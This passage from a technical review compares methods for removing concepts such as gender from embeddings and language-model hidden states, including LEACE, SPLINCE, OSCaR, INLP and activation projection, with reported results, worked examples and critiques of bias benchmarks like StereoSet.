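With regularised retraining, SPLINCE gave higher average and worst-group accuracy than the other two edits when the target and the protected label were strongly associated. The tests covered professors and gender in biographies, and toxicity and language in online comments. SPLINCE had no clear advantage on the full set of biographies, which has 28 occupations and weaker associations with gender. With a fixed classifier, accuracy was 81.3% before editing and 81.1% after either LEACE or SPLINCE, while the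 gender gap fell from 14.2 points to 12.1 with LEACE and 12.4 with SPLINCE.

Holstege and colleagues also edited the last layer of three Llama language models without retraining them. They gave the models openings such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each occupation had a stereotype score and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to remove the effect of stereotypes and keep the effect of facts. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he", so 1 means no effect.

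| Model | Stereotype, original | Stereotype, LEACE | Stereotype, SPLINCE | Factual, original | Factual, LEACE | Factual, SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models, but in two of them it raised the effect well above its original level. Both methods also slightly reversed the stereotype effect. The two-feature example may explain these results, because LEACE's new nursing feature there falls as x₁ rises with x₂ held fixed, and SPLINCE enlarges both this reversed effect and the effect of x₂.

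In a test of which occupation a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other edits in two of the three models. Applying it to more layers worsened its results. All these experiments measured only the removed concept and the protected labels, so they do not show how the edits affected other concepts.

### Making two named concepts perpendicular

Removing gender from word vectors can also remove the correct meaning of gendered words. In *OSCAR*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) tested this with a model that judges whether one sentence implies another. Using GloVe word vectors, the model gave a 97% probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch". After they projected out gender, the probability fell to 16%.

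Their alternative, OSCaR, needs two named concepts, such as occupation and gender. It edits vectors only within the plane that contains both concept directions. The occupation direction stays fixed, and the gender direction turns until the two are perpendicular. Other vectors in the plane turn by a smaller angle. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, a word on the gender direction turns by 30 degrees, and a word halfway between the two directions turns by 15 degrees.

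OSCaR rotates each vector only within the plane spanned by the two concepts, so the vector's length and its component outside the plane don't change. Its cosine similarity to any direction perpendicular to both concepts therefore stays exactly the same, even if nobody has identified that direction. Its similarity to a third concept that overlaps the plane can change. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also point out that OSCaR removes gender bias only in relation to the one attribute the user specifies.

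On GloVe vectors, OSCaR reduced the WEAT score for gender and occupation from 1.768 to 0.235, while projection reduced it to 0.618. OSCaR was given only gender and occupation as concepts, but scores also fell for gender with work and home (0.535 to 0.170) and with maths and art (0.788 to 0.307). These topics are closely related to occupations, so scores may not fall for less similar topics.

Dev and colleagues then tested how much valid gender information remained, using about 47,000 sentence pairs for each type of inference. The "neutral" pairs in the table, such as a sentence about a doctor and another about a woman doing the same thing, test for stereotypes. All figures are percentages of correct answers with GloVe vectors.

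| Edit | Neutral pairs | Valid implications | Valid contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 96.7 | 88.8 |
| Projection | 39.7 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
| INLP | 53.9 | 79.3 | 63.4 |
| OSCaR | 41.4 | 91.1 | 75.9 |

OSCaR did slightly better than projection on stereotypes and kept more of the valid information. INLP reduced stereotyped answers the most, but it also lost more valid answers than any other method.

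OSCaR does not reliably make the concepts perpendicular. Aboagye and colleagues recomputed the directions for gender and pleasantness after the edit and found that their inner product had risen from 0.029 to 0.128, and to 0.667 after ten repetitions. This happens because OSCaR rotates around the origin. If the words that define both concepts lie far from the origin in a similar direction, the edit can stretch the differences between them without making those differences perpendicular.

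Iterative subspace rectification (ISR) first moves the origin to the midpoint of the four word groups that define the two concepts. It then applies OSCaR's rotation, moves the origin back, recomputes the concept directions and repeats. The inner product of the two directions fell to 0.000 within three rounds. The WEAT score fell from 0.610 to 0.026 after ten rounds, compared with 0.385 after one use of OSCaR.

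The lowest scores come from testing on the same words that defined the edit. For gender and career or family words, ISR reduced the WEAT score from 0.846 to 0.012 on those words. When Aboagye and colleagues used half the words for the edit and the other half for the test, the score fell only from 0.908 to 0.373. INLP reached 0.184 in that test, but it weakened the distinction between male and female words. A measure of that distinction fell from 1.77 to 0.55 after INLP and stayed at 1.77 after ISR.

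ISR loses part of OSCaR's guarantee. It preserves a vector's inner products with directions perpendicular to the plane, but it can change the vector's length because it rotates around a point other than the origin. For example, rotating (2, 0) by 90 degrees around (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which reduces the length from 2 to 1.41. If a vector shortened this way also has a component outside the plane, its cosine bias on concepts perpendicular to the plane increases, as it does after projection.

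Aboagye and colleagues extended ISR to three concepts: gender, pleasantness and nationality. After five rounds, the WEAT score for nationality and pleasantness had fallen from 1.15 to 0.14, and the other two scores were below 0.01. Each concept needs its own word lists, and the researchers note that nobody has found suitable lists for non-binary gender. They did not measure associations with a fourth concept.

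### Putting back a neutral component

Zhao and colleagues call their method Subspace Projection Debiasing. It uses INLP to find the target subspace C and then replaces an embedding x with

x′ = x − P_C x + P_C m,

where m is the average described in the previous section, taken over images that are hard to classify. The user must name the target concept and label examples of it, but no other concept.

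Subspace Projection Debiasing adds the same component to every embedding, whereas WRING adds one as long as the component it removes. In the earlier dog example, the query (0.6, 0, 0.48, 0, 0.64) had a labrador bias of 0.48, which projection raised to 0.60. If the average contributes (0.3, 0.3) to the two background coordinates, the edited query has length 0.91 and a labrador bias of 0.53. A query with no background component, such as (0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.8), becomes longer, and its labrador bias falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Subspace Projection Debiasing therefore amplifies some biases and weakens others, depending on how each embedding's target component compares with the average.

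In image searches with gender-neutral captions, the method reduced over-representation in the top 100 results in all three models tested. With CLIP's ViT-B/32 model, the researchers' skew score fell from 0.172 to 0.070, and the share of captions for which the correct image came first rose slightly, from 58.9% to 59.7%. That share fell in the other two models, with the largest drop, from 80.8% to 79.1%, in XVLM, another image-text model. The researchers do not report whether the searches became more biased on attributes that the edit did not target.

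The classifier tests cover other attributes. Removing five gender directions changed accuracy on race and age by less than half a percentage point, but a linear classifier could still identify gender 67.7% of the time. Removing five age directions cut accuracy on age from 60% to 30% but lowered accuracy on race and gender by less than two points. The large losses on other attributes came from removing ten race or age directions. Adding the neutral component cannot prevent such losses. It shifts every embedding by the same vector, which leaves the differences between embeddings unchanged, and a linear classifier can cancel the shift by adjusting its constant term.

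## Shifts in reliance when a classifier is retrained

Training a new classifier on edited embeddings can cause a side effect beyond those of the editing itself. If several features predict the label in the training data, suppressing one may make the new classifier depend more on the others. This can happen even if no vector changes length. A linear classifier without a constant term gives an embedding the same label whatever its length, so the amplification factor cannot change that classifier's decisions.

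### The UrbanCars experiments

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images in which the task is to tell city cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as trucks). Each image shows a car against a background, such as an alley or a forest road, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to the car's right.

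In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. These two shortcuts are independent for a given type of car, so both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. In the test images, each shortcut matches half the time.

The researchers calculated average accuracy on the test images, weighting each group by its share of the training data. They then measured how far accuracy fell below this average when only the background was wrong for the car (the background gap), when only the object was wrong (the object gap), and when both were wrong (the combined gap). A ResNet-50 with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.6% and gaps of 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 percentage points. It was usually right when one shortcut still matched, but only 28% of the time when neither did.

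Four of the tested methods use labels for a shortcut to reduce a classifier's reliance on it. GroupDRO gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss. DI trains a separate output layer for each value of the shortcut. SUBG discards images until all groups are the same size. DFR keeps the trained network and retrains only its last layer on balanced data. The table shows the results with labels for the object but not for the background. A negative gap means accuracy was above the average.

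| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| GroupDRO | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DI | 94.2 | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| SUBG | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| DFR | 97.4 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

All four methods reduced the object gap and increased the background gap. SUBG increased the background gap most, from 15.4 to 60.2 points. When only the background was labeled, the object gap rose instead, from 11.3 points to between 13.6 and 36.4.

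The combined gap shrank in all eight cases. With SUBG, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 32.9% on images where only the background was wrong, but rose from 28.8% to 30.7% on images where both shortcuts were wrong. Anyone who looked only at worst-group accuracy would have seen a slight improvement.

SUBG's result may overstate the effect. Balancing the groups for one shortcut leaves only a tenth of the training images, and having less data may itself have made the network rely more on backgrounds. But GroupDRO and DI use all the images, and the background gap still at least doubled with both.

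None of these methods projects embeddings. DFR comes closest, because it trains a linear classifier on fixed embeddings. It had the smallest side effects, increasing the unlabelled gap by 3.7 points in one case and 2.3 in the other, but also reduced the labelled gap the least.

Methods that work without shortcut labels can also reduce reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another. EIIL infers groups from a partly trained network. After one pass through the training data, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When EIIL used the network trained for one pass, the background gap was 4.2 points and the object gap was 24.7. When it used the network trained for two passes, the background gap was 21.5 points and the object gap was 6.8.

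Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every test image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. In another test, they kept the network's embeddings fixed and retrained its last layer. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary retraining and by 36 points after retraining on images with altered textures. The six-point difference is weak evidence of a shift, because it corresponds to only three of ImageNet's 50 validation images of cartons.

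### An additive rule for shortcuts

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear model that shows exactly when suppressing a shortcut harms a group. Each input has one genuine feature, called the core, and several shortcuts. There are two labels, and each feature points to one of them. In the training data, the core points to the correct label with probability p, and shortcut j does so with probability ρ_j. The features are independent given the label. Covering a shortcut means training on inputs in which its value has been randomised, so that it no longer predicts the label.

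If the two labels are equally common and logistic regression has unlimited data, the classifier adds up the log-odds from each feature. A shortcut contributes its salience,

s_j = ln(ρ_j / (1 − ρ_j)),

with a plus sign if it points to the correct label and a minus sign if it does not. The salience of the core, s_core, uses p in place of ρ_j. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time has a salience of ln 19, or 2.94. A covered shortcut is right half the time, so its salience is 0.

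For a group in which the core is right, the margin is therefore

M = s_core + (saliences of uncovered shortcuts that are right) − (saliences of uncovered shortcuts that are wrong).

The classifier labels the group correctly exactly when M is greater than 0.

Covering a shortcut j that is right for the group lowers M by s_j, so the group changes from correct to incorrect exactly when 0 < M ≤ s_j. Covering a shortcut j that is wrong for the group raises M by s_j.

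In the worst group, every uncovered shortcut is wrong, so the margin is s_core minus the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts. Covering a shortcut removes its salience from that total and raises the margin, so worst-group accuracy never falls as coverage grows. The classifier is correct on every group once s_core exceeds the total, which can happen before every shortcut is covered.

Alavi proves the same rule for noiseless training data and a max-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap. In this case, a feature's salience is the square of its size.

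The rule fits the UrbanCars results. A classifier that ignores the object should be equally accurate whether or not the object matches the car. After standard training, accuracy on images with the wrong background was 82.2% when the object matched and 28.8% when it did not. The corresponding figures were 32.9% and 30.7% after SUBG, and 58.1% and 58.4% after DI.

### A case with three shortcuts

In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, and three shortcuts do so 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Suppose the task is to tell water birds from land birds, the core feature is the bird itself, and the shortcuts are, in order, the background, a watermark and the lighting. The saliences are 1.39 for the bird, 2.94 for the background, 1.99 for the watermark and 0.41 for the lighting. The table gives each group's margin.

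| Shortcuts that are wrong | Nothing covered | Background covered | Background and watermark covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.73 | 3.78 | 1.79 |
| Background | 0.84 | 3.78 | 1.79 |
| Watermark | 2.74 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| Lighting | 5.92 | 2.97 | 0.98 |
| Background and watermark | −3.15 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| Background and lighting | 0.03 | 2.97 | 0.98 |
| Watermark and lighting | 1.93 | −1.01 | 0.98 |
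| All three | −3.96 | −1.01 | 0.98 |

Covering the background reduces the number of correct groups from six to four. The two groups that become incorrect are those where the watermark is wrong but the background was right. Their margins, 2.74 and 1.93, were smaller than the background's salience of 2.94. The lowest margin rises from −3.96 to −1.01 but is still negative, so worst-group accuracy stays at zero. Covering the watermark as well makes all eight groups correct.

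When only the background is covered, the classifier always predicts the label that matches the watermark, because the watermark's salience (1.99) exceeds that of the bird and the lighting combined (1.79). Accuracy on unedited images like those in the training data, including those where the bird is misleading, falls from 96% to 88%.

The watermark's weight has not changed, though. It now determines every prediction only because the background no longer outweighs it. In this model, projecting out the background coordinate and keeping the old classifier would give the same margins as retraining.

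Retraining makes a difference when shortcuts duplicate each other, a case the independence assumption excludes. Suppose the bird predicts the label correctly 88% of the time, and the background and watermark always agree and are correct 95% of the time. The classifier then needs a total weight of 2.94 on the pair. If the two features are the same size, a slight penalty on large weights splits this into 1.47 each. Suppose also that in a new image the bird and background predict the correct label but the watermark does not.

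| Classifier | Margin |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.99 + 1.47 − 1.47 = 1.99 |
| Background projected out, same weights | 1.99 − 1.47 = 0.52 |
| Background projected out, retrained | 1.99 − 2.94 = −0.95 |

The old classifier still labels the image correctly after projection. The retrained one does not, because the watermark's weight has doubled.

### Tests of the additive rule

The theory assumes a linear classifier, independent features, and edits that randomise the covered shortcuts in every training input without changing the core. When Alavi edited half the inputs in a simulation, the covered shortcuts kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

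Alavi also trained deep networks to distinguish cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, that each matched the label 95% of the time. There were 512 combinations of a group, the shortcuts already covered and the next one to cover. Covering the next shortcut significantly changed the group's accuracy in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Average worst-group accuracy was 0% with no shortcuts covered, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. Two steps significantly lowered worst-group accuracy, each by less than one percentage point from a level close to zero.

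When every shortcut that is wrong for a group was already covered, covering one that is right lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points, although the prediction was no change. The drop occurred mostly when Alavi covered the last shortcut. The networks often could not recognise the animal itself, and the remaining shortcuts had been compensating for those errors.

Alavi then used eight shortcuts and covered only four. In groups where only uncovered shortcuts were wrong, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points. Anyone who suppresses some shortcuts but misses others of similar strength risks the same outcome.

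The effect was smaller in composites of real bird photographs and backgrounds. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% in the group where only the watermark was wrong, and raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. A linear classifier trained on CLIP embeddings also shifted in the predicted direction on average. However, Alavi suppressed shortcuts by editing the images, so these experiments do not test projection.

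Real attributes are often correlated, unlike the shortcuts in Alavi's model. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) measured how methods that make a classifier fairer on one attribute affect its fairness on others. The more positively correlated two attributes were, the less these methods reduced fairness on the untargeted one. This makes sense for methods that balance the training data, because if two attributes always match, balancing one also balances the other. Projecting out a single direction can have the opposite effect. In the example with duplicate shortcuts, it deleted the background but left the watermark just as predictive as before.

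### Unequal effects on groups

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

In one of their examples, the correct output is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the two spurious features are a = z₁ − 3z₂ and b = z₁ − 3z₃. The only training example has z = (1, 0, 0), so a and b both equal 1 and the correct output is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 each on z₁, a and b. After b is deleted, they are 1 each on z₁ and a, so a change in a affects the prediction one and a half times as much as before.

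Because a contains −3z₂, the deletion changes the model's effective weight on z₂ from −2 to −3, further from the correct value of 2. It also changes the effective weight on z₃ from −2 to 0, closer to the correct value. The error therefore grows for people who differ mainly in z₂ and shrinks for those who differ mainly in z₃. Khani and Liang prove that deleting a spurious feature can increase error even if the feature is statistically independent of the label in both the training and test data.

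They then trained neural networks on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version also received a separate input indicating whether the person was wearing earrings. The table shows accuracy with and without that input, averaged over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of people (%) | With earring input (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
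| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Everyone | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Removing the input raised accuracy in the worst group by 26 points but lowered it in two groups that make up 68% of the people.

Another version received both hair colour and earrings as inputs. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy for people with only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%. To measure reliance on earrings, the researchers gave the network whichever earring value made its prediction worse for each person. Removing hair colour lowered overall accuracy on this test from 68.5% to 66.7%, so the network then depended slightly more on earrings.

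The photographs still showed people's hair and earrings, so removing an input deleted an explicit signal but left the indirect evidence in place, much as projection does in word vectors.

Khani and Liang found larger changes in a classifier for toxic comments. They replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay", with a neutral token. Among comments that had contained "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones. Some of the labels were biased, which makes the result harder to interpret. In a test with images of digits, removing a spurious feature had less effect as the training data grew, so these shifts may matter most when labelled data are scarce.

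### Debiased word vectors in a biography classifier

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested what happens when a classifier learns from debiased embeddings. They trained a neural network to predict 28 occupations from about 397,000 web biographies, using different versions of GloVe word vectors that stayed fixed during training. The gender gap is again the difference in accuracy between women and men, here taken as a simple average over occupations. The researchers trained a second classifier to predict a person's gender from the network's internal representation of the biography.

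| Word vectors | Occupation accuracy | Gender gap | Accuracy in predicting gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing increased the gender gap by about 30%. It removes the gender component from neutral words but leaves it in words such as "he" and "she". About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, varying gender components had partly hidden the signal carried by the gendered words. Removing those components made that signal clearer.

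Suppose a biography has one gendered word, with a gender component of 1 for women and −1 for men, and 19 neutral words whose components vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √19, or about 2.2. If that sum is normally distributed, the sign of the total for all 20 words matches the person's gender about 68% of the time. If the neutral components are set to zero, the sign always matches.

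This probably exaggerates the effect on a neural network, which can learn to pick out "she" from the surrounding words. In the experiment, accuracy in predicting gender rose by only two points. Prost and colleagues report no measure of spread for the gender gap, so part of its increase could also be due to chance.

Strong debiasing projects the gender direction out of every word and then gives paired words such as "he" and "she" the same vector. When the researchers tested each step separately, projection raised the gap from 0.091 to 0.103, while merging the pairs lowered it from 0.091 to 0.080. They suggest that projection leaves too much difference between explicitly gendered words. Their procedure also rescales projected vectors to length 1, which enlarges any remaining difference and may also have contributed to the wider gap.

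In Ravfogel and colleagues' INLP experiment on biographies, the gender gap roughly halved. This experiment differed by projecting the representation of the whole text, so the edit also applied to the gendered words. Both experiments measured bias only on gender, the target concept.

### When projection mixes the task with the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that INLP can make a fair classifier unfair. INLP removes the direction given by the weights of a concept classifier. They prove that this classifier can use features of the main task even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly. This happens if the task features also separate the concept's two groups among the examples closest to the decision boundary, because training favors a wider gap between the groups and using the task features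 widens it.

Suppose each embedding is (m, g), where m is a profession feature and g is a gender feature, positive for women. An occupation classifier predicts "surgeon" when m is positive and ignores gender. If the gender classifier has the weights (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), projection changes the profession feature to

m′ = 0.64m − 0.48g.

After projection, a woman and a man with m = 0.5 and gender features of 1 and −1 have values of −0.16 and 0.80. The same occupation classifier rejects the woman and accepts the man. Retraining cannot fix this, because all the projected embeddings lie on a single line and a person's position on it is 0.8m − 0.6g. A new classifier can move its threshold along the line but can't separate profession from gender.

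To test this in practice, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the concept at all, so removing it should have changed nothing. One task was to detect whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Another was to predict the sentiment of tweets, with the author's race as the concept. They varied how often the label and concept agreed in the data used for INLP.

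With the task classifier frozen, accuracy on contradictions eventually fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, whenever the label and concept were associated. Retraining the classifier after every projection made the drop smaller, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when the label and concept agreed in over 80% of examples.

Stopping early does not reliably solve the problem. In an artificial task, the label was whether a text contained number words, and the concept was the text's length, which agreed with the label in 80% of examples. When the retrained classifier's accuracy first began to fall, changing a text's length shifted the predicted probability by about 10 percentage points, although the original classifier had not used length. With a frozen classifier, the shift was about 25 points.

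Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. Kumar and colleagues want to remove only features that change when the concept changes. INLP is designed to achieve linear guardedness, which makes some damage to correlated task features unavoidable. But if an occupation classifier that previously ignored gender starts using it, that is a failure by either standard.

One partial remedy is to train the concept classifier on examples with the same task label, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with one occupation at a time. Occupation then can't help predict gender, so the classifier is less likely to rely on profession features. This protects only the task that supplied the labels. Any other concept associated with gender within that occupation can still influence the classifier's weights, and projection will then remove part of it.

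## Tests across bias categories in language models

Projection can also be applied inside a language model, where it changes the model's internal vectors each time it processes a text but leaves its weights fixed. Researchers have tested whether reducing one category of bias this way, such as gender bias, increases others, such as religious bias. Some experiments found such increases, while in others several biases fell together. In a large 2025 experiment, shifts in bias are hard to separate from general damage to the model.

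### Projection during a forward pass

A language model divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector called a hidden state. The network's layers update these vectors in turn. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

To edit the model during a forward pass, researchers attach a function to a layer that replaces each hidden state h with

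h′ = h − α(h · c)c,

where c is a concept direction of length 1 and α is the strength of the edit. When α is 1, this is ordinary projection. When α is 2, the component along c keeps its size but changes sign.

Later layers can restore the component that projection removed. If the text contains "nurse", for example, a later layer may compute a female association from the word's other features. Projecting at several layers removes the component each time it returns, but also removes anything else those layers store along the same direction.

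Most language models rescale hidden states before each layer uses them and before predicting the next token, so the amplification factor matters here too. As with CLIP's label probabilities, the rescaling can change the model's confidence without changing which word is most probable. For example, two words' probabilities might have a ratio of 3 to 2 for reasons unrelated to the removed direction. If the removed share is 36%, that ratio becomes about 5 to 3. A test that checks only which word is more probable would miss the change.

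### How StereoSet scores a model

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested how debiasing one category of stereotypes affects others. They measured bias with *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), a set of 16,995 test items about gender, profession, race and religion. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the items, and Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy kept those on which at least three of five other workers agreed.

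One race item begins "My neighbor is Hispanic." The model then assigns a probability to each of three continuations:

- a stereotype, "He doesn't speak English."
- an anti-stereotype, "He went to college and is a teacher."
- an unrelated sentence, "Dogs have funny tails."

The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the stereotype is more likely than the anti-stereotype, and its ideal value is 50. The coherence score, which Chand and colleagues call the language modeling score, is the percentage of items for which at least one of those two sentences is more likely than the unrelated one. Suppose a model gives the stereotype, the anti-stereotype and the unrelated sentence probabilities of 3, 2 and 1 in a billion. The item counts as stereotyped and coherent. If an edit changes the probabilities to 1, 2 and 3 in a billion, the item no longer counts as stereotyped, but it also no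 longer counts as coherent because the unrelated sentence is now the most likely.

The combined score, known as ICAT, is

combined score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50,

where S is the stereotype score. A perfect model scores 100 and a model that always favours stereotypes scores 0. Nadeem and colleagues designed the score so that random guessing would give 50. They compare each meaningful sentence with the unrelated one separately, whereas the formula in the 2025 paper needs only one of the two to be more likely. Random guessing would pass that test two thirds of the time and get a combined score of 67.

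The combined score can fall for quite different reasons, as these invented figures show.

| Model | Coherence | Stereotype score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 90.0 | 60 | 72.0 |
| More stereotyped, equally coherent | 90.0 | 62 | 68.4 |
| Equally stereotyped, less coherent | 85.5 | 60 | 68.4 |
| Less stereotyped, much less coherent | 79.5 | 57 | 68.4 |

### Four methods on ten models

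Chand and colleagues tested ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Two of their four methods are projections at full strength (α = 1). "Logit steering" projects at the second-to-last layer, and "activation patching" at each of the last five. The third method adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The fourth, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights so that stereotypes and anti-stereotypes become equally likely.

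Each concept direction was computed from pairs of short texts, such as "He is" and "She is". Each text was represented by the average of the final layer's hidden states over all its tokens. The concept direction was the first principal component of the differences between the two averages in each pair.

This procedure has two possible weaknesses. The direction comes from the final layer, but the projection also acts on earlier layers, where the model may encode the concept differently. The principal component may also miss the concept, because standard software subtracts the average difference before computing it. If the differences for two pairs are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the gender direction is clearly (1, 0). Subtracting the average leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), so the software returns (0, 1), which is perpendicular to gender. Chand and colleagues do not say whether they subtracted the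 average.

Each method had 40 runs, one for each combination of model and target category. The table shows how often the stereotype score decreased in the target category.

| Method | Runs with a lower target stereotype score |
|---|---|
| Projection at one layer | 35.0% |
| Projection at five layers | 42.5% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 45.0% |
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |

An edit that moved scores up and down at random would reduce the target bias about half the time, so neither projection reduced it reliably. BiasEdit's result is hard to compare with the others because the researchers trained it on StereoSet items. Nadeem and colleagues released StereoSet without a training set because they wanted to measure bias in models that had not trained on the test.

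Chand and colleagues evaluated all 160 runs on all four bias categories. The combined score improved significantly on the target category in 20.6% of runs (33 of 160) and worsened significantly in 31.5% of off-target evaluations (151 of 480). They conclude that debiasing one category often harms others because models represent the categories in overlapping ways.

### Did the bias move elsewhere?

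We can't answer this from the two headline percentages because they count different outcomes. The paper does not report how often the combined score significantly worsened on target or improved off target. It also does not split the percentages by method, so we don't know how much of the harm came from projection.

The averages suggest that debiasing damaged the model generally rather than moving bias from one category to another. When debiasing targeted profession, the combined score for profession fell by 3.16 points. When it targeted race, the profession score fell by almost the same amount, 3.20 points, and the race score fell by 1.70. If removing racial bias had pushed bias into profession, we would expect the profession score to fall noticeably more when race was the target than when profession was.

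A drop in coherence explains at least part of the losses. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, generally by more in smaller models. This also casts doubt on some apparent benefits. BiasEdit produced the three largest off-target reductions in stereotype scores, but coherence fell by more than 20% in one of those cases.

A plot of stereotype scores alone is more relevant because it leaves out coherence. It shows a dense cluster of runs in which the target score fell but stereotyping rose elsewhere. However, the paper gives no count of these runs. If off-target scores rose or fell at random, about half of the successful runs would be in this group.

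These results also don't test the geometric argument well, because projection usually failed to lower the target stereotype score. In Gerych and colleagues' image searches, by contrast, projection cut the target gap by about two thirds or more.

Religion showed both the largest beneficial and the largest harmful side effects, which Chand and colleagues take as a sign that it is closely entangled with other categories. They also give a simpler explanation, that the test has only 78 items on religion, compared with 242 on gender, 827 on profession and 976 on race. With a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60, a change on one item moves the combined score by 2.3 points for religion and 0.2 for race.

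The number of comparisons matters more for the averages than for the individual results. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 12 significant declines in 480 evaluations, far fewer than the 151 found. This assumes that the individual tests were sound, and the paper does not describe them. The average declines for profession have p-values of about 0.03. With 16 pairs of target and evaluation categories, a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.003. The tests also treat 40 runs as independent although they come from only ten models.

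### Removing a random direction

Chand and colleagues do not report a control that removed a random direction, so we cannot tell whether the losses came from removing a bias direction or would have followed any edit of similar size.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. They edited one layer of the model with a strength of 8. On questions about age, the unedited model chose the stereotyped answer 51% of the time. Removing a random direction, as a control, did not change this share. Removing the average difference between stereotyped and other answers lowered it to 43%, and removing a direction found by principal component analysis raised it to 54%.

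Removing a random direction as a control rules out side effects of the editing code, but not side effects of making an edit as large as the debiasing one. Each of the model's hidden states has 3,584 numbers, so removing a random direction removes on average 1/3,584 of the state's squared length. Removing a direction computed from the model's own hidden states may remove much more. A fairer control would remove an unrelated direction that accounts for the same share of squared length as the debiasing direction.

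*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses a more demanding placebo for edits that add a direction. It compares differences between names from two racial groups with differences between names from the same group. The same-group differences were much less effective at turning approvals into denials, but they were also much shorter vectors, which may explain part of the gap.

Projection does not always damage coherence. On StereoSet, Li and colleagues' edit changed the coherence score by at most 1.6 percentage points in the four models they tested.

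### Earlier tests on smaller models

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) had already found that lower stereotype scores can come with worse language modelling. The survey compared five methods on BERT, GPT-2 and two other models. Two of the methods, INLP and SentenceDebias, were projections. SentenceDebias removes principal components from sentence embeddings.

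SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's stereotype score for gender from 62.7 to 56.1, the largest improvement for that model. But it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, from 30 to 65. StereoSet's coherence score doesn't always reflect such damage. After INLP, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 30 to 43, yet its coherence score rose from 91.0 to 91.6. The coherence score tests whether a model can tell a sensible sentence from an unrelated one, which is apparently much easier than predicting ordinary text.

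A lower stereotype score can also mean more bias in the opposite direction. On CrowS-Pairs, another test of stereotypes, SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's score for religion from 62.9 to 35.2. The new score is further from the unbiased score of 50, but it counts as a large improvement by the measure of success that Chand and colleagues use. The test has only 105 items on religion, and Meade and colleagues warn against relying on it alone.

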